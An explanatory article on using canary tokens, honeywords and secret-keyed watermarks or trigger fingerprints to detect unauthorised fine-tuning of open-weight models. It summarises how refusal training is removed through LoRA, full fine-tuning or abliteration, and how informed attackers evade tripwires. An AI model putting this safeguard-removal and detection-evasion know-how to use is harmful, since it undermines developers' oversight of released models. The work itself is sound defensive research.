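# Canary tokens and watermarks as tripwires for unauthorised fine-tuning of open-weight models

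## Open weights and how their safeguards are removed

A canary token is a piece of data that no legitimate user has reason to touch, planted in a computer system to alert its owner when anyone does. An open question in AI security is whether a developer could plant a similar mark in a language model before publishing it for download, and later use the mark to detect that someone has trained the safeguards away. This is harder if that person knows how the marking scheme works. Canary tokens are unrelated to benchmark canary strings, which are unique lines of text that help developers keep test questions out of training data, and to stack canaries, which are values in a program's memory that expose an overflow when they change.

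### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers. The multipliers are the model's weights, or parameters, and training sets their values. A finished model is essentially a large file of weights, with anywhere from under a billion to hundreds of billions of entries.

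*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone can freely download its weights. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies sit on other people's machines. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and filter inputs and outputs. Someone running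 a downloaded model can leave the filters off, which leaves only the protection the developer has trained into the weights.

Most of that protection is refusal training. After its first and longest phase of training, a model predicts text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests on any subject. Developers then train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer they rated well more likely. Among other things, the model learns to decline requests for help with a weapon. The knowledge it would need to answer them usually remains in the weights.

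Anyone with the file can continue the training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and people do it all the time for ordinary reasons: to teach a model legal vocabulary, a minority language or a company's house style. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The cheaper and very common alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), and the altered model computes with

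*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

LoRA adjusts fewer numbers than full fine-tuning because *r* is kept small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with *r* = 16 adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The add-on's maker can distribute it as a small separate file, which leaves the original weights unchanged and alters the model's behaviour only when the two are combined. The maker can also add *BA* to *W* and publish the result as a single new model.

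Two other routine operations change weights without training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so a model of 70 billion parameters shrinks from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 35 at 4 bits and runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models with a common ancestor, most simply by averaging them, in the hope of combining the models' skills. Both operations can alter nearly every number in the file. The most obvious tripwire, a checksum, therefore can't single out unauthorised fine-tuning. It can show in seconds that a file differs from the original, but nearly every derivative (a model made by altering another model's weights) differs too, and most people who make derivatives have done nothing objectionable.

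### Removal with and without training

Refusal is easy to undo because developers add it late in training and it changes the model fairly little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early results. Yang and colleagues reversed safety training with roughly a hundred examples, and Lermen and colleagues did the same to Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open-weight model from Meta, using LoRA and less than $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. These results are old for the field, and the models are no longer considered strong, but later work has given little reason to think that removing safeguards now costs more.

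A person with the weights can also stop the model from refusing without any training, by editing the weights directly, which practitioners call abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to abliterate.

A detector that looks for traces of training, such as a general drift of the weights or the fading of something the model once memorised, may find few or none after a direct edit to the weights that used no training data and left most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Similarly, if a developer designs a mark to survive fine-tuning, or to break under it, nobody can be sure how the mark will respond to direct edits without testing it against them. The event worth detecting is therefore safeguard removal by any method. Fine-tuning is a poor proxy for it, because safeguards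 can be removed without fine-tuning and most fine-tuning has some other purpose.

### What makes a change unauthorised

Whether a developer has forbidden a change depends on the licence, and licences vary widely. Google, for example, has released different generations of its open-weight Gemma models under opposite kinds of terms.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover the earlier models and allow people to modify and redistribute them under certain conditions. The term "Model Derivatives" covers modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and separate models trained to imitate it. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the use restrictions in the new agreement, provide a copy of the terms, and prominently mark modified files as modified. The restrictions are in Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans using Gemma or its derivatives for dangerous, illegal or malicious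 activities. These include "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and intentionally driving the model to act against the policy.

A person who fine-tunes Gemma to answer requests for malware seems plainly to breach the policy. The policy does not define "safety filters", so a reader could take the phrase to mean separate screening software rather than a disposition inside the weights, though the clause about intentionally driving the model would catch many of the same cases. Both clauses also depend on intent. A hospital that accidentally weakens Gemma's refusals by fine-tuning it on clinical notes has not tried to remove safeguards, but its weights might look much like those of someone who had.

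If a user breaches the agreement, Google may terminate it, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict usage "remotely or otherwise". It could plausibly do this with a hosted service, but it is hard to see how it could with a file on a private disk. Casper and colleagues write that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies already in circulation.

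Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the announcement of 2 April, presents the release as the first in the Gemma family under the Apache 2.0 licence, and promotes the change to developers as freedom from "prescriptive terms of service". Section 2 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) grants everyone a perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works and distribute them. The licence does not list forbidden uses. Its conditions apply to redistribution, and the relevant one, section 4(b), requires modified files to "carry prominent notices stating that You changed the files".

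| | Earlier Gemma models | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Gemma Terms of Use with the Prohibited Use Policy | Apache 2.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Allowed, on conditions | Allowed |
| Deliberate removal of safeguards | Forbidden, on the natural reading of the policy | Allowed |
| Redistribution of a modified model | Use restrictions must go with it; notice of modification | Copy of the licence; notice of modification |
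| Can Google withdraw the permission? | Yes, for breach | Copyright licence irrevocable |

So the same act, on two models from the same developer, is a breach of contract in one case and within the user's rights in the other, though what the person later does with the stripped model may break the law in either case. Under the Apache licence, "unauthorised fine-tuning" hardly exists, and about the most a developer could learn from an alarm about a licence breach is that someone has redistributed a modified copy without the notice. Even under the stricter terms, a mark in the weights can at best record that the model was changed in some way. Whether the change was allowed depends on the contract and on what the person was trying to do.

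Google reports more than 100,000 Gemma variants and over 400 million downloads. Any test for forbidden changes has to work at that scale, and most of the variants are presumably legitimate.

### Where prevention stands

Detecting unauthorised fine-tuning would matter less if developers could make safeguards that it couldn't remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test of whether they can, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials to find the settings that did the most damage. They measured damage with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to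 how compliant, specific and convincing it is. They accepted a setting only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The last condition makes the results useful. When the team dropped it and maximised only the harmfulness score under full fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will comply with harmful requests but may not be able to give much useful help.

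With the condition in place, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special hardening reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so LoRA was almost as effective despite needing less compute. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any attack, so the attacks don't account for all of these scores. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less, which supports the older finding that people weaken safeguards without meaning to.

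The hardened models did little better. TAR had the best result, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but its hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. The defences had some effect against a deliberately weakened attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. Booster, for example, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong version of the same attack, every model scored at least 0.82 with either of the two defences that the team had specially tuned.

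One of the nine attacks perturbs the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so no mark in the weights could detect it. This attack was comparatively mild on the 7–8B models.

The 21 models in the study have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, although the University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes them as leading models. Preliminary runs on two bigger models did not suggest that larger models are safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under LoRA, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B came out level with or slightly above its 8B version. The team also tested only safeguards that train a model to refuse harmful requests, not those that keep it from having harmful knowledge.

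The ignorance approach has the better record. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the data before training, the model has no hidden knowledge for a short fine-tune to uncover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, describes filtered training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Casper and colleagues are more guarded. Filtering seems to work well when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, but much less well for simple tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, and nobody has settled how to handle subjects like computer security, where the harmful and useful knowledge are largely the same.

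Bengio and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in November 2025, in an update to the international scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. They wrote that researchers and companies were exploring ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but that recent studies had reversed such unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. They concluded that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but grants that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. TamperBench, which came later than both, gives no reason to revise that judgement. Casper and colleagues go further and treat the problem as permanent, because anyone can undo any model's safeguards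 with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They therefore consider making removal laborious the realistic aim.

One response is to assume from the start that safeguards will be removed. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company fine-tuned its own gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, to judge the worst that release could lead to. The altered model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model. Such tests inform the decision to release a model, but they don't help anyone find out afterwards who has altered it or how.

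This is why researchers are interested in detection. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they list provenance and forensics among the five areas where open-weight models need new tools. The *Singapore Consensus*'s priorities for open-weight models also include tools for tracing where harmful models in circulation came from. A watermark in the weights could be one such tool.

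### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any such test works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the test flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Neither number means much without the other, because a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

Suppose 10,000 derivatives of a model are in circulation and 100 of them have had their safeguards removed. A test with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 198 of the other 9,900. Fewer than one in three of the 288 alarms is genuine. If the false alarm rate drops to 0.1%, there are about 10 false alarms and the same 90 true ones, so about nine in ten alarms are genuine. When true cases are rare, the usefulness of an alarm depends far more on the false alarm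 rate than on a few extra percentage points of detection.

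## How canaries are planted, triggered and judged in intrusion detection

False alarms are an old complaint in intrusion detection, the practice of monitoring a computer system for signs of a break-in. Spitzner (2003) remarked in *HoneyTokens*, an exchange between security specialists on two mailing lists, that 5,000 alerts a day was not unusual for many organisations, while a honeypot, a decoy computer that does no real work, might produce 5 or 10 in the same network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so almost any connection deserves attention. Honeytokens apply the same reasoning to individual pieces of data.

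### From bait files to honeytokens

Defenders were planting canaries before the term existed. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, found German hackers searching his machines for defence information to sell to the KGB. Tracing their connection took time, so he kept them online by writing files that would appeal to them, as Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004) describe in *Honeyfiles*. The files also gave a postal address for requesting more documents, so that a request would help Stoll find the sender.

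Augusto Paes de Barros coined the term "honeytoken" on 21 February 2003, replying to a message in which Spitzner had recommended honeypots (decoy computers) for detection. Paes de Barros suggested using decoy accounts and documents as well. A honeytoken would be information that should never travel across the network, so if a monitor detected it there, something was wrong. Spitzner forwarded the idea to a second mailing list the same day.

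*Honeytokens and detection* (Spitzner, April 2003) applied honeytokens to database theft. Thieves were copying millions of credit card numbers, and the database owners sometimes took months to notice. Spitzner suggested mixing fake numbers in with the real ones and setting the network monitor to look for the fakes. He also hoped that card companies would issue numbers for this purpose, because an invented number might match a real one.

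A longer paper by Spitzner for Symantec (2003) contains the example that later writers repeat most often. A hospital has a database of perhaps millions of patient records, which hundreds of staff are allowed to use. The rules on who may see which record are complicated, and a monitor that enforced them would produce many false alarms. Spitzner's solution is to add a record for a made-up patient called "John F. Kennedy" and monitor only that record. No doctor or nurse needs to open it, but an employee browsing for interesting names probably will.

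The same paper describes a planted email to a company's chief financial officer, containing a login for a honeypot disguised as a financial server. If the company puts a different login in each executive's mailbox, the login that someone tries on the server shows which mailbox they have been reading. In most later systems, the defender likewise makes every token unique and records where it is.

Yuill and colleagues built the idea into a file server in 2004. Any user could designate a file as a honeyfile, ideally one with a name like "passwords.txt", and the server emailed that user whenever someone opened it. They put the alarm on the server because an intruder who had taken over a user's computer could have found and disabled an alarm there. An intruder usually couldn't see what was in the file without opening it and triggering the email.

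Yuill and colleagues tested their honeyfile system on three skilled computer security students, who broke into a server full of manuals and error reports for a mainframe. Each student opened at least one honeyfile. Three people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the students found the material dull and did not search it carefully. Yuill and colleagues also list cases in which honeyfiles work badly. In a folder that many people share, legitimate users will keep opening the bait by mistake, and search programs will open it too. An intruder who first records which files the owner uses, and opens only those, will never touch the bait.

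### One token from creation to investigation

A canary token is a honeytoken with a built-in way of reporting to its owner. Many use the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers consult to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Canarytokens' *DNS Canarytoken* explains the basic type, which the security company Thinkst offers through a free website. The site generates a previously unused hostname and links it to the user's email address. When any computer looks up that name, the query reaches Thinkst's servers, and Thinkst emails the user. The lookup alone triggers the alert, so the intruder doesn't have to log in to anything or visit any page. The hostname can also carry about 125 bytes of extra data, enough to record, for instance, the name of the machine that made the query.

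Thinkst also makes tokens that look like credentials, such as access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Thinkst Canary, the company's commercial service, creates a valid AWS key with no permissions, so Amazon recognises the key but the holder can't do anything with it. Thinkst then watches Amazon's logs for any attempt to use it. According to Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, the alert can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive because it passes through Amazon's logging system. A few unusual commands don't appear in the logs, so Thinkst Canary also checks several times a day whether anyone has used the key.

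The owner then has to put the token where an intruder will look and an honest user won't. Canarytokens' *Getting Started* suggests leaving an email with a tempting link unread in the owner's inbox. Someone who has broken into the mailbox may click the link, which the owner knows to avoid. Each token needs a note of where it is, because an organisation may eventually have thousands, and an alert labelled "test" is of little use to its recipient.

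Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an intrusion at Grafana, a software company. Grafana had planted AWS keys among the passwords and other secrets that its code repositories use on the hosting site GitHub. Some keys were available to all the repositories and others to only one. On 26 April 2025 an intruder exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub process and copied some of the secrets. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, a program that finds and tests credentials, to see which ones worked. When TruffleHog tried one of the planted keys on Amazon, Thinkst detected the attempt and an alert appeared in Grafana's internal chat.

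Since Grafana knew where it had put each key, the alert also showed its staff where the intruder had got in. The company writes that it contained the intrusion within minutes. Its investigation ended on 12 May and found no changes to its code and no access to production systems or customer data. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know how many intruders have passed through other companies' networks without touching a token. But the case illustrates how little a token depends on the method of attack. Grafana did not need to know about the flaw in advance, only that a thief would probably try any credentials they found.

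### What an alert proves

An alert proves that a person or program used the token, but it usually doesn't prove who did it or why. Spitzner warns in his Symantec paper that an employee who copies a planted document may be confused about where to look, and that the company will need other evidence of intent.

Grafana had the same experience. Before the company announced its tokens internally, several employees set them off while looking around, and the security team had to ask each of them what they had been doing. Announcing the tokens reduces these false alarms but may warn a dishonest employee. Tokens in public repositories also cause false alarms, because automated scanners constantly search them for exposed keys. The alert normally includes the internet address the contact came from, but an intruder using a virtual private network (VPN) will appear to be somewhere else.

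A honeytoken's low false alarm rate comes almost entirely from where the owner puts it. Nearly every contact with a token in an unused folder is suspicious, but if the same detection technology were used on a public web page, almost all of its alarms would be false.

### Do intruders fall for them?

*WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), a work-in-progress paper on combining several kinds of deception, summarises the best-known experiment on honeytokens in a database, by Shabtai and colleagues. Students played bankers who decided on loan applications. They earned a commission for each loan they approved for the bank, and a larger one if they broke the rules and referred the customer to a private lender. Shabtai's team added fake applications that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the bank detected all the loans that students had diverted.

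A fake application can only directly expose someone who diverts that application, so the result presumably means that every dishonest student took at least one fake. This is about what one would expect from people who cheat repeatedly. If a banker diverts *m* applications at random and a fifth of the list is fake, the chance of taking at least one fake is

1 − 0.8<sup>*m*</sup>,

which is 67% for 5 applications, 89% for 10 and 99% for 20. The large commissions on the fakes should raise these figures. But a banker who diverts a single application at random has an 80% chance of getting away with it. A fifth of the list is also a lot of fake data, and a real bank might not tolerate so much.

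The published abstract of the research, *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016), also reports that users had difficulty telling the generated records from real ones. To the researchers' surprise, users they had warned about the honeytokens behaved no differently from the others. The researchers had told these users that some records were fake, but not which ones.

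*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports what happens when intruders know more about the deception. The experiments used decoy computers instead of planted data, but the participants were professionals whom companies hire to break into their networks. In the first study, a team of three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team did not know about the decoys, which were 19% of the machines on its part of the network. It aimed 83% of its exploits at the decoys, and when exploits failed, the members tended to blame their typing or their tools.

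Before the second attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team became more cautious and went after different machines, but still could not avoid the decoys. Before the third attack, the researchers said there were decoys but had removed them, and the team confidently identified several real machines as fake. For the fourth attack, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The team still found the decoys hard to identify, but they now knew what set off the alarm and avoided triggering it by using slower and older techniques and sending no traffic of their own across the network.

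This is the closest the deception experiments come to testing an informed adversary, and it suggests that knowing how a tripwire works is very different from knowing that it exists. The evidence is from a single team that had already attacked the same network three times, twice with decoys on it. The detailed knowledge also led the attackers to use slower methods, which gave the defenders more time. That extra time matters less if no one is waiting for the attacker to make a mistake.

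In the follow-up, the Tularosa study, more than 130 professionals each worked alone on a test network. The version with decoys contained 50 real machines and 50 fake ones. Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before breaking into a real machine. They aimed 52% of their commands at decoys, close to the decoys' share of the network, so they seem to have treated real and fake machines alike. Participants who were told there might be deception on the network targeted twice as many decoys on average as those who were told nothing. The participants had little time and no live defenders to worry about, which may have made them more reckless than a patient intruder.

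Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organisations in a pilot project by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not want to advertise that they use deception, although there is some evidence that intruders become less confident when they know about it. The Centre planned to deploy two million honeytokens, along with many other decoys, to gather evidence on when deception works. The size of this plan suggests that the existing evidence is weak.

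### Tokens that intruders recognise, and tokens that never report

All these results depend on decoys looking real, and commercial tokens often have recognisable features. Landsborough and colleagues cite researchers who found that Thinkst's AWS keys shared a fixed run of characters, that its document tokens came from a single template, and that its PDF files contained a disguised link to the company's domain. Grafana paid for Thinkst's commercial version partly for this reason. TruffleHog recognises the free AWS tokens without contacting Amazon, so the intruder in April 2025 would not have set off that alarm if Grafana had used free tokens.

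Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tried to make tokens more convincing by adapting them to the organisation that plants them. An ordinary generator might produce a correctly formatted key with the username "admin". PHANTOM instead uses the company's own domain, service names and naming habits. Weinberg generated 32 tokens with PHANTOM and 32 from plain templates, covering eight types of token for four imaginary organisations, and gave each a believability score:

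*B* = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × fit with the organisation + 0.2 × statistical normality + 0.3 × human acceptance.

Each component runs from 0 to 1. PHANTOM's tokens averaged 0.778 and the template tokens 0.576. Both scored about the same on format (0.876 and 0.842). The biggest measured difference in content was in fit with the organisation (0.705 and 0.396). Weinberg also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, and that the share of tokens scanners would flag fell from 39% to 13%.

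The last two results are weaker than they sound. Human acceptance was calculated by a formula, mostly from the fit score, with no people judging the tokens, and the three scanners were simulations that Weinberg wrote for the study. The scoring program also adds points for names that belong to the organisation, which PHANTOM inserts, so its tokens were almost bound to score higher. The study provides reasonable evidence that generic tokens look generic, but it is still unknown whether an experienced intruder would believe PHANTOM's tokens.

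Even a convincing token can fail to raise an alarm, because the intruder's actions must reach a system that the defender can see. A document token commonly contains a remote image or link, which alerts the owner when the reader's software tries to fetch it. Landsborough and colleagues point out that if the intruder copies the document to a computer with no internet connection and reads it there, the fetch fails and the owner may never be alerted. A honeyfile on a server avoids this weakness because the server detects the copying itself, but it can't detect what happens to the copy afterwards.

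### Honeywords and the thief who knows the scheme

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes a system of decoy passwords that raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with one. The system still works if the thief has read the paper.

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess on their own computer and look for a match. This works well because many people choose weak passwords. The thief then logs in with the right password, and the site cannot distinguish the thief from the user.

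With honeywords, the site stores *k* hashes for each user, in random order. Juels and Rivest recommend *k* = 20. One is the hash of the real password, and the other 19 come from decoys, the honeywords, which the user never needs to know about. A second, well-protected computer called the honeychecker stores a single number for each user, the position of the real password in the list. A login then works as follows:

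1. The site hashes the password that the person typed and looks for it in the user's list.
2. If it is not there, the site refuses the login as an ordinary mistake.
3. If it is there, say in position 7, the site sends the username and the number 7 to the honeychecker.
4. If the real password is in position 7, the login goes ahead. If not, the honeychecker raises an alarm, because the person has typed a honeyword.

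Suppose a thief has stolen the whole file, worked out all 20 passwords for an account and knows exactly how the system works. The file doesn't show which password is real, so if all 20 are equally plausible, the thief can only pick one at random. That gives a 1 in 20 chance of getting in and a 19 in 20 chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is 1 in 400.

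Juels and Rivest also cover the case where the passwords are not equally plausible. They call a method of generating honeywords ε-flat if a thief who guesses has at most an ε chance of picking the real password, and so at least a 1 − ε chance of setting off the alarm. The lowest possible ε is 1/*k*, or 5% with 20 passwords. Even a much worse method may be useful. If a thief has only a 25% chance of setting off the alarm at each account, the chance of at least one alarm after ten accounts is about 94%. The thief can avoid the alarm by not guessing, but then gains nothing from the stolen file.

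Good decoys are hard to produce. One of Juels and Rivest's methods replaces the last few characters of the password with random ones of the same type. If the user's password ends in an English word, it will stand out among 19 decoys that end in gibberish. They concede that there is no proof that such decoys are equally plausible. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (2018) calls the task "a deep and sophisticated challenge" and notes that Juels and Rivest had supported their methods only with heuristic arguments. Another method avoids most of the problem by having the site choose the last three digits of every new password at random. The decoys have different random digits, so nothing in the list distinguishes the real password, but users have to remember three digits they did not choose.

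Honeywords can also cause false alarms. A user may enter one by mistyping their password, though the site can prevent most such errors by choosing honeywords that differ enough from each other. Someone who knows a user's real password may be able to guess a honeyword and submit it to cause trouble.

The guarantee holds only if the defender keeps the secret somewhere the thief has not reached, and the thief can test a guess only by logging in, where the defender sees it. If the thief also obtains the honeychecker's list, the site is only as safe as it would have been without honeywords. If the thief has an encrypted archive that the user locked with the same password, the thief can try all 20 candidates on it offline, find the real one and log in without raising an alarm.

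A developer who puts a mark in a language model could meet the first condition by keeping the key to the mark private. It is less clear that the developer could meet the second, because someone who has downloaded the weights can change them and test the result on a private computer as often as they like without the developer seeing.

### A canary in a model file

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how the company's security team used a Thinkst DNS token to make a canary for model files. The canary works because loading a pickle file can run code. Pickle is Python's standard way of saving objects and was for a long time a common format for AI models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include almost any command, so malicious code in a stranger's file will run as soon as someone loads it.

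NVIDIA's team used the same weakness for defence. They added a short piece of code to a model file so that loading the model triggers a lookup of a unique hostname. The model otherwise works as before, and the person loading it sees nothing unusual. In their example, a security engineer gives the file a name like "super_secret_model" and leaves it in a private storage area. When an intruder downloads and loads it months later, the lookup sets off an alert. The company can then find out how the intruder got into the storage area.

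This is a true canary token, because nobody should be loading that file. The developer of an openly published model, however, wants people to load it, so a beacon in a model as popular as Gemma would produce a huge number of alerts from ordinary users. None of these alerts would show whether the user then fine-tuned the model, let alone removed its safeguards.

The method also depends on the file format. NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which developers now commonly use to publish open-weight models. A safetensors file consists of a short header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. To load it, a program reads the header and copies the weights into memory. The file can't carry a beacon because it contains no instructions for the program to run. A pickle file can, but the beacon is lost if someone saves the same weights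 in another format.

A different format would not solve the underlying problem, because the weights are only numbers, and separate programs on the user's computer run or fine-tune the model. One of these programs would have to open a network connection to send the developer a message, and the user decides which programs to run and whether the computer is online.

The closest thing to an exception is a model that its developer has trained to include a canary token's web address in some answers. If a person clicked on the address, or an AI agent with internet access followed it, the developer would get an alert. Someone working offline would never trigger the alert, and an attentive user would notice the strange address. The developer would also learn only that someone had followed the link, which an ordinary user of an unaltered model might do too.

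A mark in the weights cannot raise an alarm by itself. To detect it, the developer has to obtain the altered model, or at least be able to query it, and then run a test.

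## The case for a watermark that survives fine-tuning

A robust watermark is a secret-keyed mark in the weights that stays detectable after someone alters the model. This seems to make it useless as a tripwire, because the mark should look the same whether or not the safeguards are still there. But once a developer can recognise an altered model, it is easy to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Suppose a website offers a chatbot without naming the model behind it. The developer could proceed as follows:

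1. Query the chatbot and test its answers for the watermark. A positive result means that the site is running the developer's model or a derivative of it.
2. Send the chatbot a standard set of harmful requests and grade the answers, for instance with StrongREJECT.
3. Compare the grade with the original model's. If the original refuses and the chatbot complies, the safeguards are no longer working.

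Combining the refusal test with the watermark identifies the derivatives that have stopped refusing. The refusal test alone would show only that some chatbot answers harmful questions, and the watermark alone would flag every legitimate variant. The combination works however the safeguards were lost, whether through LoRA, full fine-tuning or a direct edit, as long as the watermark survives. The comparison in step 3 is needed because some models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, refuse little to begin with.

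Most researchers who design these marks are concerned with property rather than safety. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* that their main motivation is to help companies enforce their licences, and that developers could also learn how people use and misuse their models. Their experiments, like most in this field, therefore cover step 1 and not the refusal test.

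### Secret questions with fixed answers

A trigger fingerprint is a secret question that the developer has trained the model to answer with a fixed response. The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a neural network to respond in a hidden way to a secret input. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018) proposed that owners use backdoors to watermark their own networks.

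*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) gives the current version for language models. The developer chooses a trigger prompt *x* and a target answer *y*, and trains the model to answer *x* with *y*. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it *x* and sees whether the reply begins with *y*. Ordinary users should never set off the trigger by accident, and the model should remain as useful as before. The trigger should also resemble normal text, because whoever runs the suspect model may filter out strange-looking prompts. The paper assumes an adversary who has all the weights and may know that they contain a fingerprint, but not what it looks like. Ferguson-Walter's attackers were in a similar position when they knew about the decoys but had not yet read the user guide.

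*DNF* (2026) compares its method with two earlier designs. Instructional Fingerprinting uses instructions that a normal user would be very unlikely to type, and they all lead to the same answer. HashChain uses natural questions and a cryptographic hash to choose a different answer to each, so someone who discovers one question-answer pair can't disable the others by blocking that answer.

A developer would normally plant several pairs, since one match could be a coincidence and an altered model may have forgotten some of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, describe how to weigh the result. If an unmarked model would give the secret answer with probability *p*₀, the chance that it does so at least *t* times in *N* attempts is

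P(*X* ≥ *t*) = Σ<sub>*k* = *t*…*N*</sub> C(*N*, *k*) *p*₀<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*₀)<sup>*N* − *k*</sup>,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *N* attempts. This probability is the test's p-value. With *p*₀ = 0.01 and ten questions, three correct answers already give a p-value of about 0.0001, so the fingerprint can lose most of its pairs and still be convincing. Xu and colleagues report values below 10<sup>−200</sup> for unaltered Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with trigger fingerprints. Such a number depends on the assumed *p*₀ and on treating the attempts as independent, so it is best read as "unmistakable" and not as a literal probability.

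Trigger fingerprints are easy to plant and check, because language models memorise well and the test only compares strings of text. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that this reliance on exact strings also makes them fragile. Services often add their own instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation, and these can stop the model from giving the memorised answer. Unusual questions and answers are also easy to spot and block.

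Two designs from September 2026 try to avoid this by spreading the evidence over many ordinary answers. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) encoded the owner's signature in a model's answers to natural yes-or-no questions and recovered it from three open-weight models. If the signature were a random pattern of 64 yeses and noes, an unrelated model would match about 32 of them, and would match 50 or more only about once in 280,000 tries. A marked model could therefore get a dozen answers wrong and still be recognisable.

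*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) introduces PROSE, which trains a model to use private templates in the conclusions it writes on a chosen subject. The developer asks new questions on that subject and counts how often the templates appear. The test recognised the marked models in all 57 combinations of model and condition and didn't flag any of the unmarked models. This is a good result, but a few dozen trials can't show that false alarms are rare enough for a developer to check thousands of services.

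### A secret bias in word choice

A watermark can also be a slight preference for certain words. The method began as a way to label text that a company's own chatbot had written. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and give every token in their vocabulary a score, or logit, before choosing the next one. The probability of a token is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) changes the scores at each step:

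1. A function of a secret key and the preceding token or tokens splits the vocabulary in a way that looks random. A fraction γ of the tokens goes on the "green list" and the rest are red.
2. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.
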